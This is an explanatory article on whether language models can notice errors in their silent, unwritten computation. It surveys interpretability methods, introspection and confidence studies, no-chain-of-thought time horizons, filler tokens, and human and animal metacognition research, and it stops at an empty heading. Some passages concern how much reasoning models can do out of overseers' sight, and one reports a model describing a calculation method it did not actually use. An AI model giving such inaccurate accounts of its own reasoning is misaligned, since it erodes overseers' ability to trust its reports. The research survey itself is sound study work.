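# Can language models sense when their own silent computation has gone wrong?

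## What does it mean for a model's silent computation to go wrong?

A language model is a neural network that continues text one small piece at a time. Given a question, it can write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, before it answers, or it can answer immediately. When it answers immediately, any intermediate work happens in the numbers inside the network. This unwritten work is silent computation, and it resembles mental arithmetic.

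People doing sums in their heads sometimes sense a mistake before checking their work. Psychologists study this ability as part of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Since about 2023, a growing number of AI researchers have asked whether language models have a similar ability. This matters in practice because, when a model computes silently, the reader has no chain of thought to check line by line and sees only the answer and any doubt the model expresses about it.

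Suppose a model is asked to "multiply 6 by 7, then subtract 5" and to reply with only the number. The intermediate result is 42, and the correct answer is 37.

### How one pass can hold an unwritten step

The network first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, one component (attention) moves information between tokens, and another (a block of artificial neurons) transforms the information at each token. The numbers that carry information from layer to layer are called the model's activations. After the last layer, the network uses the final token's activations to assign a probability to every possible next token.

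A model's output probability is the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer. If the model splits "37" into two digits, the output probability is P(3) × P(7 | 3). With values of 0.98 and 0.95, this is about 0.93. Researchers usually work with the logarithm, here about −0.07, which is close to zero for a likely answer and more negative for a less likely one.

In an idealised pass, the early layers bring 6, 7 and "multiply" together at the token where the answer will begin. Middle layers turn them into a pattern of activations that represents 42. Later layers combine that pattern with "subtract 5" to produce one that makes "37" more likely as the output, and 42 never appears in the text.

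Real networks are messier, but researchers have found steps of this sort in them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, completes the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answered "Austin", and the researchers found intermediate activations that represented Texas, a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then changed the activations directly, which is called an intervention. When they replaced the Texas pattern with a California pattern from a similar prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

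Arithmetic is closer to the running example. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, expressions such as 2 + 3 * 3 and looked inside the model for the intermediate result, 9, which it doesn't write out. Their main tool was the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion step to an earlier layer's activations to show which tokens they favour. The intermediate result was the top token in at least one layer for 2,799 (63.6%) of the 4,401 expressions that the model answered correctly. The remaining cases are hard to interpret because a model can encode a number in a form that the logit lens misses. The researchers also excluded expressions that the model got wrong, where faulty intermediate results are most likely to be found.

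### Fidelity and correctness

Suppose the model replies "43". It may have computed the product as 48 and then subtracted correctly. Suppose that in another run it computes the product as 44 and subtracts 7. The two errors cancel, and it replies "37". A model might also have seen this exact question many times in training and recall 37 without computing the product at any layer.

| What happens inside the network | Answer | Is the answer right? | Did the required steps take place? |
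|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 7 = 42, then 42 − 5 | 37 | yes | yes |
| 6 × 7 = 48, then 48 − 5 | 43 | no | no, the product is wrong |
| 6 × 7 = 44, then 44 − 7 | 37 | yes | no, both steps are wrong |
| recall of a memorised answer | 37 | yes | no, neither step occurs |

A model's answer can be correct even when its silent computation lacks fidelity, meaning that it didn't carry out the steps the task requires. For example, the model may simply remember the answer to a familiar sum, which is harmless. This becomes a problem when the question changes to "multiply 6 by 8, then subtract 5" and the model has no remembered answer to use.

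Researchers can have trouble telling whether a model calculated an answer or recalled it. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) examined two-step factual questions that models must answer without writing the middle step. One asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to work out the year, 1984, and then the host, but it can also reach "United States" because that phrase often appears near the actor's name. By their analysis, 85% of the questions in an earlier test set were open to shortcuts, so a high score on that set is weak evidence that a model performed the hidden step.

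Errors that leave the answer correct are also common in written reasoning. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that grades written reasoning step by step against a supplied text, found that 49.5% of the chains with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer. Sometimes the model had relied on remembered facts that happened to agree with the text, and sometimes it corrected itself later. The figure is not an estimate for silent computation, but it makes the canceling slips in the table look less contrived.

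Fidelity can also be a matter of degree. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues found that the route through Texas ran alongside a more direct association between Dallas and Austin, and both contributed to the answer. A network may also use a sound method that textbooks don't teach. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 silently, one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, which was not how it had computed the sum, though the method it did use was sound. To judge fidelity, we therefore first have to decide which steps a task requires. An instruction like "multiply, then subtract" specifies those steps more clearly than most questions do.

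### Three kinds of failure

A wrong answer is the easiest failure to identify, because an answer key suffices. A reply of 43 is wrong whatever produced it.

A wrong hidden step is a failure of fidelity even if the final answer is right. Finding one requires looking inside the network. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a rare case in which researchers traced an error to its source, though the error was in written reasoning. The model had to evaluate 7 * ((5 + 9) + 7) and, after finding 14, multiplied it by 7 too early and wrote 98. The source was a single internal component associated with multiplication. When the researchers suppressed that component, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and went on to the correct answer, 147. If the model had answered without writing out its steps, the premature 98 would have left no visible trace.

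An experimenter can also disturb the computation from outside. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered known parts of a model's internal state and then asked the model whether anything had changed. Some runs were sham trials, with the same questions but no alteration, so that a model that always answered "yes" would earn no credit. This method is useful because the experimenter knows what changed, where, and by how much, while a natural slip has to be reconstructed afterwards. Ferrara also separates three easily confused outcomes: whether the task answer stays right, whether the alteration affects the model at all, and whether the model can report it. A disturbance in the middle of the running example could leave the answer at 37 and still count as something to report.

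Disturbances that experimenters impose are an imperfect substitute for ordinary errors. The pattern for 48 is normal in a network and is wrong only because the question was 6 times 7, whereas a pattern that an experimenter adds may be out of place for almost any question. A model could in principle detect an added pattern but not the mistaken 48, or the reverse, so success at detecting one kind of failure doesn't by itself show that the model can detect the other.

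### Where a sign of trouble could appear

If the model wrongly computes the product as 48, the error might show in four places. One is the output probability of "43", which might be lower than usual. But it might equally be high, because the later layers received 48 and correctly subtracted 5.

The model's stated confidence is the text it generates, in words or as a number, when someone asks how sure it is. The model generates this text separately from its original answer, and the stated confidence may not match the output probability.

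Researchers can also look for errors in the activations themselves by using a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from them, such as whether the coming answer will be wrong. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) used probes on arithmetic inside written chains of thought. The best probes read the number the model was about to write with about 92% accuracy and the correct result with 80 to 90% accuracy. A mismatch between the two readings would be a sign of error for the researcher, but it would not show whether the model itself uses that information.

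The remaining place to look is the model's behaviour. It may decline to answer, change its answer, or reject it on review. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, multiple-choice questions with the option to abstain. A rise of 0.1 in the model's confidence cut the odds of abstaining by about 43%, even after adjusting for how hard the same question was for GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI. Abstaining therefore reflected more than how hard the questions were in general.

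These signals can differ for the same answer, so measuring one does not measure the others. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models answer multiple-choice questions without a chain of thought, rate their confidence, and later decide whether to stand by each answer or abstain. He scored the signals by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Output probability scored 0.62 to 0.80, while confidence stated on a scale of verbal labels scored 0.53 to 0.65. The stated confidence predicted the later decision to abstain considerably better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

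### Privileged access

A signal can be accurate without being based on the computation it is supposed to assess. For example, a model might answer 100 short multiplications and 100 long ones, stating 95% confidence on every short one and 30% on every long one. If it gets 95 of the short ones and 30 of the long ones right, its confidence matches its success rate exactly, and its AUROC across the whole test is about 0.85. Among the long multiplications alone, the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, because they all receive the same confidence. The model is often right to doubt its long multiplications, but it has sensed nothing about any particular one, and anyone with the questions and the model's past results could have given the same ratings.

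This model lacks privileged access, which would let it give reports that depend on its internal states and that nobody could produce from the input or the visible output alone. The idea comes from the philosophy of mind, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger. People know whether they are hungry without observing their own behaviour, as anyone else would have to.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe the same problem for factual questions. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a predictor can forecast its errors from the subject alone. They call this question-side information, as opposed to model-side information such as whether the model holds the particular fact. The problem also affects probes. Activations encode the question along with everything else, so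 a probe that predicts errors may have learned only which questions are hard.

One way to tell the difference is to compare models. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer various questions and found that one model's self-assessment matched another model's performance about as well as its own. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Models were no better at judging their own temperature from a sentence they had written than at judging another model's.

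Researchers disagree about how strictly to define introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition, under which an accurate self-report counts as introspection if the internal state it describes helped to cause it. Song and colleagues object that this would cover a person who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone else has used on them, and reports a fever. They require a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The stricter standard suits the present question better. A model that rereads its own "43", redoes the sum and reports a slip has usefully caught an error, but any reader with the question and the reply could have done the same.

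A system may have privileged access to its internal states and still not monitor itself. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew unusually large. These reports would depend on internal states and would often be true, but the rule would not represent those states as the system's own. The researchers therefore also ask for second-order computation, a separate process that evaluates the first.

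### What studies usually measure

Most studies of confidence in language models measure correctness, and few measure fidelity. The standard definitions are based on correctness too. For example, the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) defines metacognitive sensitivity as how well confidence separates correct responses from incorrect ones. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) also treats an error as a wrong answer, although it examined an unusually full set of signals for silent computation: output probability, stated confidence, activations and review behaviour on trivia that Gemma 3 27B answered without written reasoning.

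The choice affects how to interpret results. If a model is highly confident in the 37 that it reached through 44 − 7, that confidence counts as a success in a study of correctness but as a miss in a study of fidelity.

Correctness dominates largely because fidelity is hard to establish. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, shows that probes can mislead in both directions. Merin used prompts that differed in a single token to show that a digit copied from the question was present in the activations just before the answer, but an ordinary probe trained on some 45,000 questions read it with at most 52% accuracy. A failed probe therefore does not show that a value is absent. Irrelevant numbers and even a colour word also left traces in the same place, so a successful probe may be reading the question rather than the result of a calculation.

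A value can also be present in the activations without affecting the answer. When Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, had to name the capital of the country in which a given city lies, Merin found the unwritten country in the activations at two positions. At the earlier one, replacing the country's pattern with another country's usually changed the answer to match. At the last token before the answer, a probe could read the country with 92 to 100% accuracy from the middle layers on, but replacing everything at that position had no effect. To show that an intermediate value of 48 led a model to its wrong answer, a researcher would need to find 48 in the activations, rule out that the probe was picking up the 6 and the 7, and show that replacing 48 with 42 changes the answer from 43 to 37.

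## How much can models work out silently, and where do they fail?

Without writing out any steps, the newest models can answer questions that would take a person many minutes with pencil and paper. They also get many such questions wrong, and researchers have begun to find where in the network the computation fails.

### How long a task can a model complete silently?

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has measured this ability in minutes of human work. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, tool use and other areas. Prompts and limits on the output format kept the models from writing any reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), before they answered.

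To find how long each question takes a person, the researchers used recorded times for some benchmarks, small trials for others, and estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. For each model, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating its success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the time at which this curve crosses 50%. GPT-5.5 has a horizon of about three minutes, so it gets roughly half of three-minute questions right.

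This horizon has doubled about every 373 days, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 167 to 691 days. Earlier research found a doubling time of 182 days on software tasks where models may reason in writing. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute the separation to written reasoning, which has produced most of the gains since then.

Because some of the human times are estimates, the researchers also measured difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing, needed to solve the question in any of eight attempts. By this measure, GPT-5.5 can silently handle problems that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and that figure doubles every 437 days. Both measures can overstate how much a model computes silently, because some questions test recall and take little computation. But forcing a model to answer at once may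 understate what it can do, because the situation may be unfamiliar.

Newer models have already passed the median forecast of about seven minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide because Astra solves nearly everything in the test suite, which has too few long questions to show where it starts to fail. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes on mathematics alone. Astra's improvement was especially clear on tasks that require sequential steps, such as puzzles and chains of look-ups.

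A time horizon measures how often a model answers correctly. At its horizon, a model is wrong half the time, but the time horizon doesn't measure whether the model is less confident in its wrong answers.

### Filler tokens

Researchers can give a model more room to compute without letting it reason in words by putting filler between the question and the answer, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100. The filler contains no information about the question, but each extra token passes through every layer and can use information from the question through attention. This gives the model more places to hold intermediate work. Filler doesn't add layers, so the extra room is mainly for parallel work. The method leaves the model unchanged, unlike designs that reason in continuous hidden states.

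Early tests on commercial models found no benefit from filler text. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) recount in *Reading Between the Dots* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research later found gains in newer models that had no special training to use it. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on fairly easy competition mathematics problems rose from 45% to 51% when the filler was a count to 300. Repeating the problem several times had much the same effect.

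Greenblatt described this as very basic metacognition, meaning that the model had some control over what it computed while processing the filler. Commenters proposed simpler explanations. Extra tokens might just allow more operations in parallel, or the prompt's mention of extra space might lead the model to treat the task as one where a correct answer is expected. A follow-up test on Opus 4.5 gave evidence against the second explanation, because the filler affected performance but changing what the prompt said about it made almost no difference. The first explanation is still plausible, and Greenblatt conceded that "metacognition" was probably the wrong word. Even if the model can control what it computes, that is a different ability from noticing that the computation has failed.

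The gains also vary widely between models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations and on multiplications of two four-digit numbers, with and without a count to 100. The results for seven of the models show the range.

| Model | Arithmetic, without → with filler | Multiplication, without → with filler |
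|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, rising from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic. That result is less certain, because the company's interface didn't let the researchers insert the filler themselves, and selection effects may have inflated it. GPT-5.5 had almost no room to improve, since it already solved 99.8% of the arithmetic problems. Most of the other models still often fail at silent arithmetic. Opus 4.5 gets more than 40% of these problems wrong even with filler, which provides plenty of natural errors for testing whether a model's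 confidence drops.

### Where an addition goes missing

Filler is also a convenient place to look for hidden steps. Brauer and colleagues studied DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large models whose activations outside researchers can inspect. In one task, the models added two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 + 6 = 80). In another, they solved chains of equations with arbitrary names and numbers, so they had to compute every intermediate value instead of recalling it. On the equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The gains were smaller for adding two facts, from 21% to 24% for DeepSeek V3 and from 27% to 36% for Kimi K2.

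The researchers then applied the logit lens to every layer at every filler token. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts correctly, the first number was most visible in the first few filler tokens and the second number a little later. Their sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were still visible but the correct sum was not.

The correct sum was missing, as expected when a model is about to give a different one, but both facts were present. The model therefore failed when combining the facts, after it had recalled them. Separate questions about tungsten and carbon would not have revealed the problem.

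To check that DeepSeek V3 uses the information stored at the filler positions, the researchers replaced it with the information stored there for a second question. They used 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, such as the age at which Mozart died. The replacement typically raised the second question's answer from about 96th to about 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

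Brauer and colleagues also tried to recover the hidden values without knowing them in advance. Their procedure collects the tokens that the logit lens finds across the filler, removes those that appear for every question, and gives the 50 strongest to a second language model, the judge, which guesses what the first was computing. With the better of two judges, the guesses included the right values 82 to 94% of the time, depending on the task and model. Without a judge, the right values were among the top two tokens in 35 to 85% of cases. The judge relies partly on context, such as fragments of the names of chemical elements, and it did not improve the results on the equations, which contain no such clues.

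These rates cover only questions that the model answered correctly. They show that an outside observer can often read a hidden step that went well, but they are weaker evidence that the same procedure would detect a wrong step. The tasks were also chosen to have intermediate values that are single words or numbers.

### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens treats an earlier layer's activations as if they were in the last layer's format. They often aren't, especially early in the network, which makes the result unreadable. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) describes a four-step method, called the Jacobian lens, that corrects for this.

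1. Take the activations at one layer and one token, and call them h. A tiny change to h will change the final layer's activations at that token and at later ones. A table of derivatives, called a Jacobian matrix, records how strongly each number in h affects each number in the final layer.
2. Average these matrices over many token positions and 1,000 different texts. This gives a single matrix J for each layer. Averaging removes effects peculiar to one text and keeps the general tendency of a pattern to make the model say particular words, either immediately or later.
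3. Multiply h by J, which translates the activations into the final layer's format.
4. Apply the model's usual final conversion, which scores every token in its vocabulary, and read the tokens at the top of the list.

In symbols, lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h)). The function norm rescales its input, W is the matrix the model itself uses to convert activations to token scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. If J leaves h unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

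The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, which it answered correctly without writing any steps. The lens showed 21 reaching the top of the list about 70% of the way through the network, 42 somewhat later, and 49 in the last layers. The model had computed the values in the order the problem requires.

Such intermediate values can affect the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the reply. Swapping the spider pattern for the ant pattern made Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer 6 instead of 8. Across 50 two-step factual prompts, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

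### A small reportable workspace

Only about 25 of the lens's word patterns are noticeably active at any moment. The part of the activations made up of these patterns, which the researchers call the J-space, never accounts for more than 10% of their variation, but it has a disproportionately large role in silent reasoning. In a test on 90 two-step prompts, the researchers split their representation of each intermediate concept into a part inside the J-space and a much larger remainder outside it. Swapping in another concept's inside part changed the answer to match in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented the change from spreading into the J-space.

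Removing the strongest J-space patterns reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero. The model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Accuracy on school-level mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, which suggests that it can store some intermediate values in its writing instead.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace in neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, the brain does most of its processing in separate specialised systems, and a small selection of information becomes available to all of them and to speech. The comparison fits partly because the model can report what is in the J-space. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 silently chose soccer when asked to think of a sport. When the researchers replaced the pattern for soccer with the pattern for rugby, the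 model named rugby.

This makes it more plausible that a model could report a faulty step. If it wrongly computes 6 times 7 as 48, the 48 may well be in the part of its activations that it can report. But the model can have a reportable 48 without anything in its activations marking it as wrong.

Some computation also bypasses the J-space. When Claude continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, although no character count appeared in the J-space. The count did appear when Claude was asked for it. An error in such routine processing might never reach the part of the network that supplies the model's reports. The lens also misses some concepts because it can only identify those that correspond to a single token. Swaps involving number words often failed, either because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or because it represents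 them in a form that the lens doesn't match.

One experiment hints that the J-space may register failures. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence without thinking about a named concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The concept appeared in the J-space anyway in nearly every trial. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared there in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% before the model was trained as an assistant. Neither appeared when the researchers asked the model to think about the concept.

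Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, suggests that Claude seems to notice when its control fails. The paper it summarizes is rightly more cautious. The evidence doesn't show that failure causes the words taken as signs of noticing, because the instruction not to think about something might produce them by itself. The model almost always failed, so there were hardly any successful trials for comparison.

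The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, discuss error monitoring in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), their commentary on the paper. They distinguish making information available throughout a system from the system's monitoring of itself, and find good evidence for the first in Claude but only preliminary signs of the second. They write that it would be important to document whether the J-space encodes the model's confidence, its detection of errors, and the limits of its knowledge. They mention the "damn" result as "something similar", but that experiment concerned control over a thought, and nobody has yet used it to test whether Claude detects an error in a calculation.

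### How small errors build up

If a model gets each step of a problem right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it gets all k steps right with probability p^k. With p = 0.9, it gets every step right 81% of the time on a two-step problem, 73% on three steps, 59% on five and 35% on ten. At seven or more steps, it is more likely than not to make at least one mistake. With p = 0.99, it gets all ten steps right 90% of the time.

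Real steps vary in difficulty and depend on one another, so Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning*, use a more general product. Each factor is the chance of getting a step right given that all the earlier ones were right. Their experiments allowed written reasoning, so they are only indirect evidence about silent computation, but the same arithmetic applies. The product measures fidelity, the chance that every step is correct, and the final answer can be right more often than every step is.

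Good self-monitoring would require a model's confidence in its answer to account for possible errors at every step. If 90% confidence is appropriate for each step of a five-step problem, then the product, 59%, is appropriate for the answer. A model whose confidence reflected only the last step would still assign the answer 90%.

Omanic (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a set of 967 expert-checked four-step questions, lets researchers compare how models do on the individual steps and on the whole question. One question asks which political party, in the country of citizenship of the person who wrote *Candida*, was founded as many years before 1968 as there are ways to choose a committee of three from seven people. Bernard Shaw wrote the play, the country is Ireland, there are 35 possible committees, and the party is Fine Gael, founded in 1933. Models were asked both the full question and its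 four parts, each with four possible answers.

When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered the parts separately, with the earlier answers filled in, it got 86%, 87%, 85% and 66% of them right. Multiplying these figures gives about 42%. It scored 49% on the full questions when it had to answer directly, but the test is multiple-choice, so it will sometimes guess the right answer after getting a part wrong. With written reasoning, it scored 71%.

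The last step is hard even with the correct earlier answers. The average error rate on that step was about 28% with correct earlier answers and 33% with the models' own answers. So earlier mistakes do carry forward, but in this test they account for only a small part of the errors on the last step. Each answer went into the next question as text, so the comparison shows how errors spread between written answers, not within a single silent pass.

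When models had correctly answered all four parts of a question separately, they still got the full question right only about 60% of the time, on average across models, without writing out their reasoning. Writing it out raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points. Some of the correct parts were probably lucky guesses, so missing knowledge may explain some of the failures, but the large gain from writing suggests that many arose in combining the parts. Brauer and colleagues saw the same kind of failure inside DeepSeek V3. A model that based its confidence on whether it knew each part would be equally confident on all these questions and get about four in ten wrong.

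## How do psychologists test whether people notice their own errors?

A person who does a sum in their head reveals only the answer, as does a model that computes silently. Since the 1960s, psychologists have developed ways to test whether people notice their own mistakes. The people and animals in these experiments usually respond without writing out any steps, so their computation is silent too. Most of the experiments score only whether the answer is right, not whether the hidden steps were.

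### Correcting errors without feedback

Rabbitt (1966) gave people fast, continuous tasks with either four or ten possible responses to each signal. People corrected many of their errors although nobody pointed them out, and the corrections came 100 to 150 milliseconds faster than ordinary correct responses. Someone who noticed a mistake and then started over would be unlikely to respond that quickly, so the right response was probably already under way when the wrong one came out.

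Rabbitt later compared the mind to a committee that announces a decision before all the votes are in, so late votes can reveal a mistake (Yeung and Summerfield, *Metacognition in human decision-making*, 2012). The comparison fits his finding that people catch fewer of their errors when the signal appears only briefly, which leaves them less to process after they respond.

People can correct an error without noticing it. Some corrections follow the error within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and people may make them even when told not to. Deliberately reporting an error is slower and easier to disrupt. In one experiment that Yeung and Summerfield describe, people had to look away from a target that suddenly appeared. They corrected all their mistaken glances but noticed only half of them. A brain signal that occurs within about 100 milliseconds of an error was equally strong whether or not they noticed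 the error. A later signal, at 200 to 400 milliseconds, appeared reliably only when they did. These results are a reason to measure a model's corrections separately from its stated confidence.

### Confidence ratings and feelings of knowing

The most common method is to ask people after each decision how sure they are. They tend to be more confident when they are right, even when the experimenter keeps the difficulty constant. People usually know at once that they made a mistake if the task was easy but rushed, whereas if an image was hard to make out, they are often unsure but rarely certain that they were wrong.

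People can notice their own errors partly because they keep processing what they saw after they decide. Yeung and Summerfield describe an experiment in which people watched a cloud of moving dots and pushed a handle towards a target on the left or the right. The dots vanished as soon as the hand began to move, but people sometimes changed direction on the way, more often from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Since nothing new was on the screen, they must have used information that had arrived too late to affect the first decision.

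Other ratings concern answers a person hasn't produced. In a feeling-of-knowing test, people who can't recall the answer to a question estimate whether they would recognise it before taking a multiple-choice test. Their estimates are better than guesses but far from perfect. In 1990, Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens developed a standard framework for such judgements. They divided thinking into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which receives information about the task (monitoring) and can change how it proceeds (control). A feeling of knowing is monitoring, and a decision to keep searching one's memory is control. Because the feeling comes before the answer, it can only predict a failure, not detect one that has already happened.

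### Opt-out tests with animals

Animals can't describe their confidence, so researchers use the opt-out test, which lets an animal choose between taking a small, certain reward and attempting a task for a larger one (Watson, *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?*, 2024). If the certain reward is half the size of the larger one, opting out earns a larger reward on average whenever the animal's chance of success is below 50%.

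The psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues trained two rhesus monkeys to look at a series of images and then judge whether another image had been among them. According to Discover's *Monkeys Show They Know What They Know*, the monkeys could respond "there", "not there" or "don't know". A monkey could learn to answer "don't know" to certain kinds of question, such as those about images from the middle of the series, without consulting its memory.

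Robert Hampton's experiment with rhesus monkeys addresses this problem more directly. The monkeys saw an image and, after a delay, had to pick it out from others. On some trials they could decline the test and receive a less preferred food instead. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a paper on arctic foxes that reviews the earlier work, reports that the monkeys declined more often after long delays, when they remembered less. They could have simply learned to decline after long delays. But *Towards a comparative science of emotion* notes that they were also more accurate on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they couldn't decline. If delay alone determined their choices, accuracy at any given delay would be the same on both kinds of test.

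In another experiment, Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace had monkeys answer and then bet on the answer. The monkeys placed the high bet more often after correct answers than after errors. This is closer to noticing an error, because they were judging answers they had already given.

Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, review the rival explanations. An animal might learn from rewards which situations to avoid, so researchers have delayed the feedback or moved the animals to new tasks. It might also opt out only because no other response is strong enough to compete with opting out. Experimenters address this by offering the choice to opt out before the test appears or by asking for a bet afterwards. Researchers now generally agree that great apes and some macaques can monitor some of their own thinking, but the evidence on capuchin monkeys remains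 unclear.

A harder objection to rule out is that an animal can be uncertain, and act on it, without representing that it is uncertain. Fleming (2024), in *Metacognition and Confidence*, makes a similar point about monkeys that judged the direction of moving dots and could choose a safe reward instead. Variation in their brain activity predicted when they would choose the safe reward, even when the dots were the same. But the monkeys may have assessed how clearly the dots were moving, not how likely their own answer was to be right. The abstention test on Gemma 3 27B, described earlier, has the same form and the same ambiguity.

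### Errors in mental arithmetic

*Oops, scratch that! Monitoring one's own errors during mental calculation* (Fernandez Cruz, Arango-Muñoz and Volz, 2016) describes the closest human parallel to a model's silent arithmetic. The study analysed the responses of 28 people, who saw sets of three numbers, such as 07, 16 and 25, and had at most 2.5 seconds to decide whether the middle number was the average of the other two. They then had two seconds to report whether they felt they had made an error. This limit was meant to capture a spontaneous feeling and leave little time to recalculate. When they felt no error, they rated their confidence from 1 to 6. They received no feedback during the experiment.

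People got 74% of their answers right and reported a feeling of error after 21%. The researchers calculated an accuracy score, called gamma, by subtracting the number of answers where the feeling didn't match the result from the number where it did, then dividing by the total. The average was 0.74, which means that feeling and result matched for about 87% of answers. A person who never felt an error would have matched on 74% of answers and scored about 0.48. The feelings were therefore informative, but less so than comparing 0.74 with zero would suggest.

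People also seemed partly aware of errors they didn't report. Their average confidence was 3.4 when they felt no error but were wrong, compared with 5.1 when they were right. They took about 1.6 seconds over both right and wrong answers, so slowness alone doesn't explain how they told them apart. Difficulty did play a part, since people felt more errors when the middle number was close to the true average, whether their answers were right or wrong. The results don't show how much of the confidence gap would remain between right and wrong answers to equally hard questions.

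The study measured whether people's answers were correct, not whether the calculations behind them were. With 19, 25 and 29, the average is about 24, so the correct answer is "no". Someone who miscalculates the average as 23 will also answer "no". If that person then reports an error, the study counts a false alarm, although the calculation did go wrong.

To study how one silent step feeds into another, Jérôme Sackur and Stanislas Dehaene asked people to add two to a digit or subtract two from it, then compare the result with five (*The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations*, 2009). The second step appeared to start before the first had finished, initially using the original digit. For example, a person told to add two to 4 should compare 6 with five, but the comparison would start with 4 and at first favour the wrong answer. People could perform either step alone on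 a digit they hadn't consciously seen, but they couldn't perform the two together.

This is a close human counterpart to a model that has both facts but fails to combine them. However, the experiments measured how the steps run, not whether people notice when they run badly. People may be unable to notice some parts of such processing. In *Limits on Introspection*, Corallo, Sackur and colleagues (2008) asked people after each trial to estimate how long they had taken. The estimates closely followed the real times when people did one task. When two tasks overlapped, the second had to wait for the first, and the estimates left out this delay completely.

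### First-order and second-order confidence

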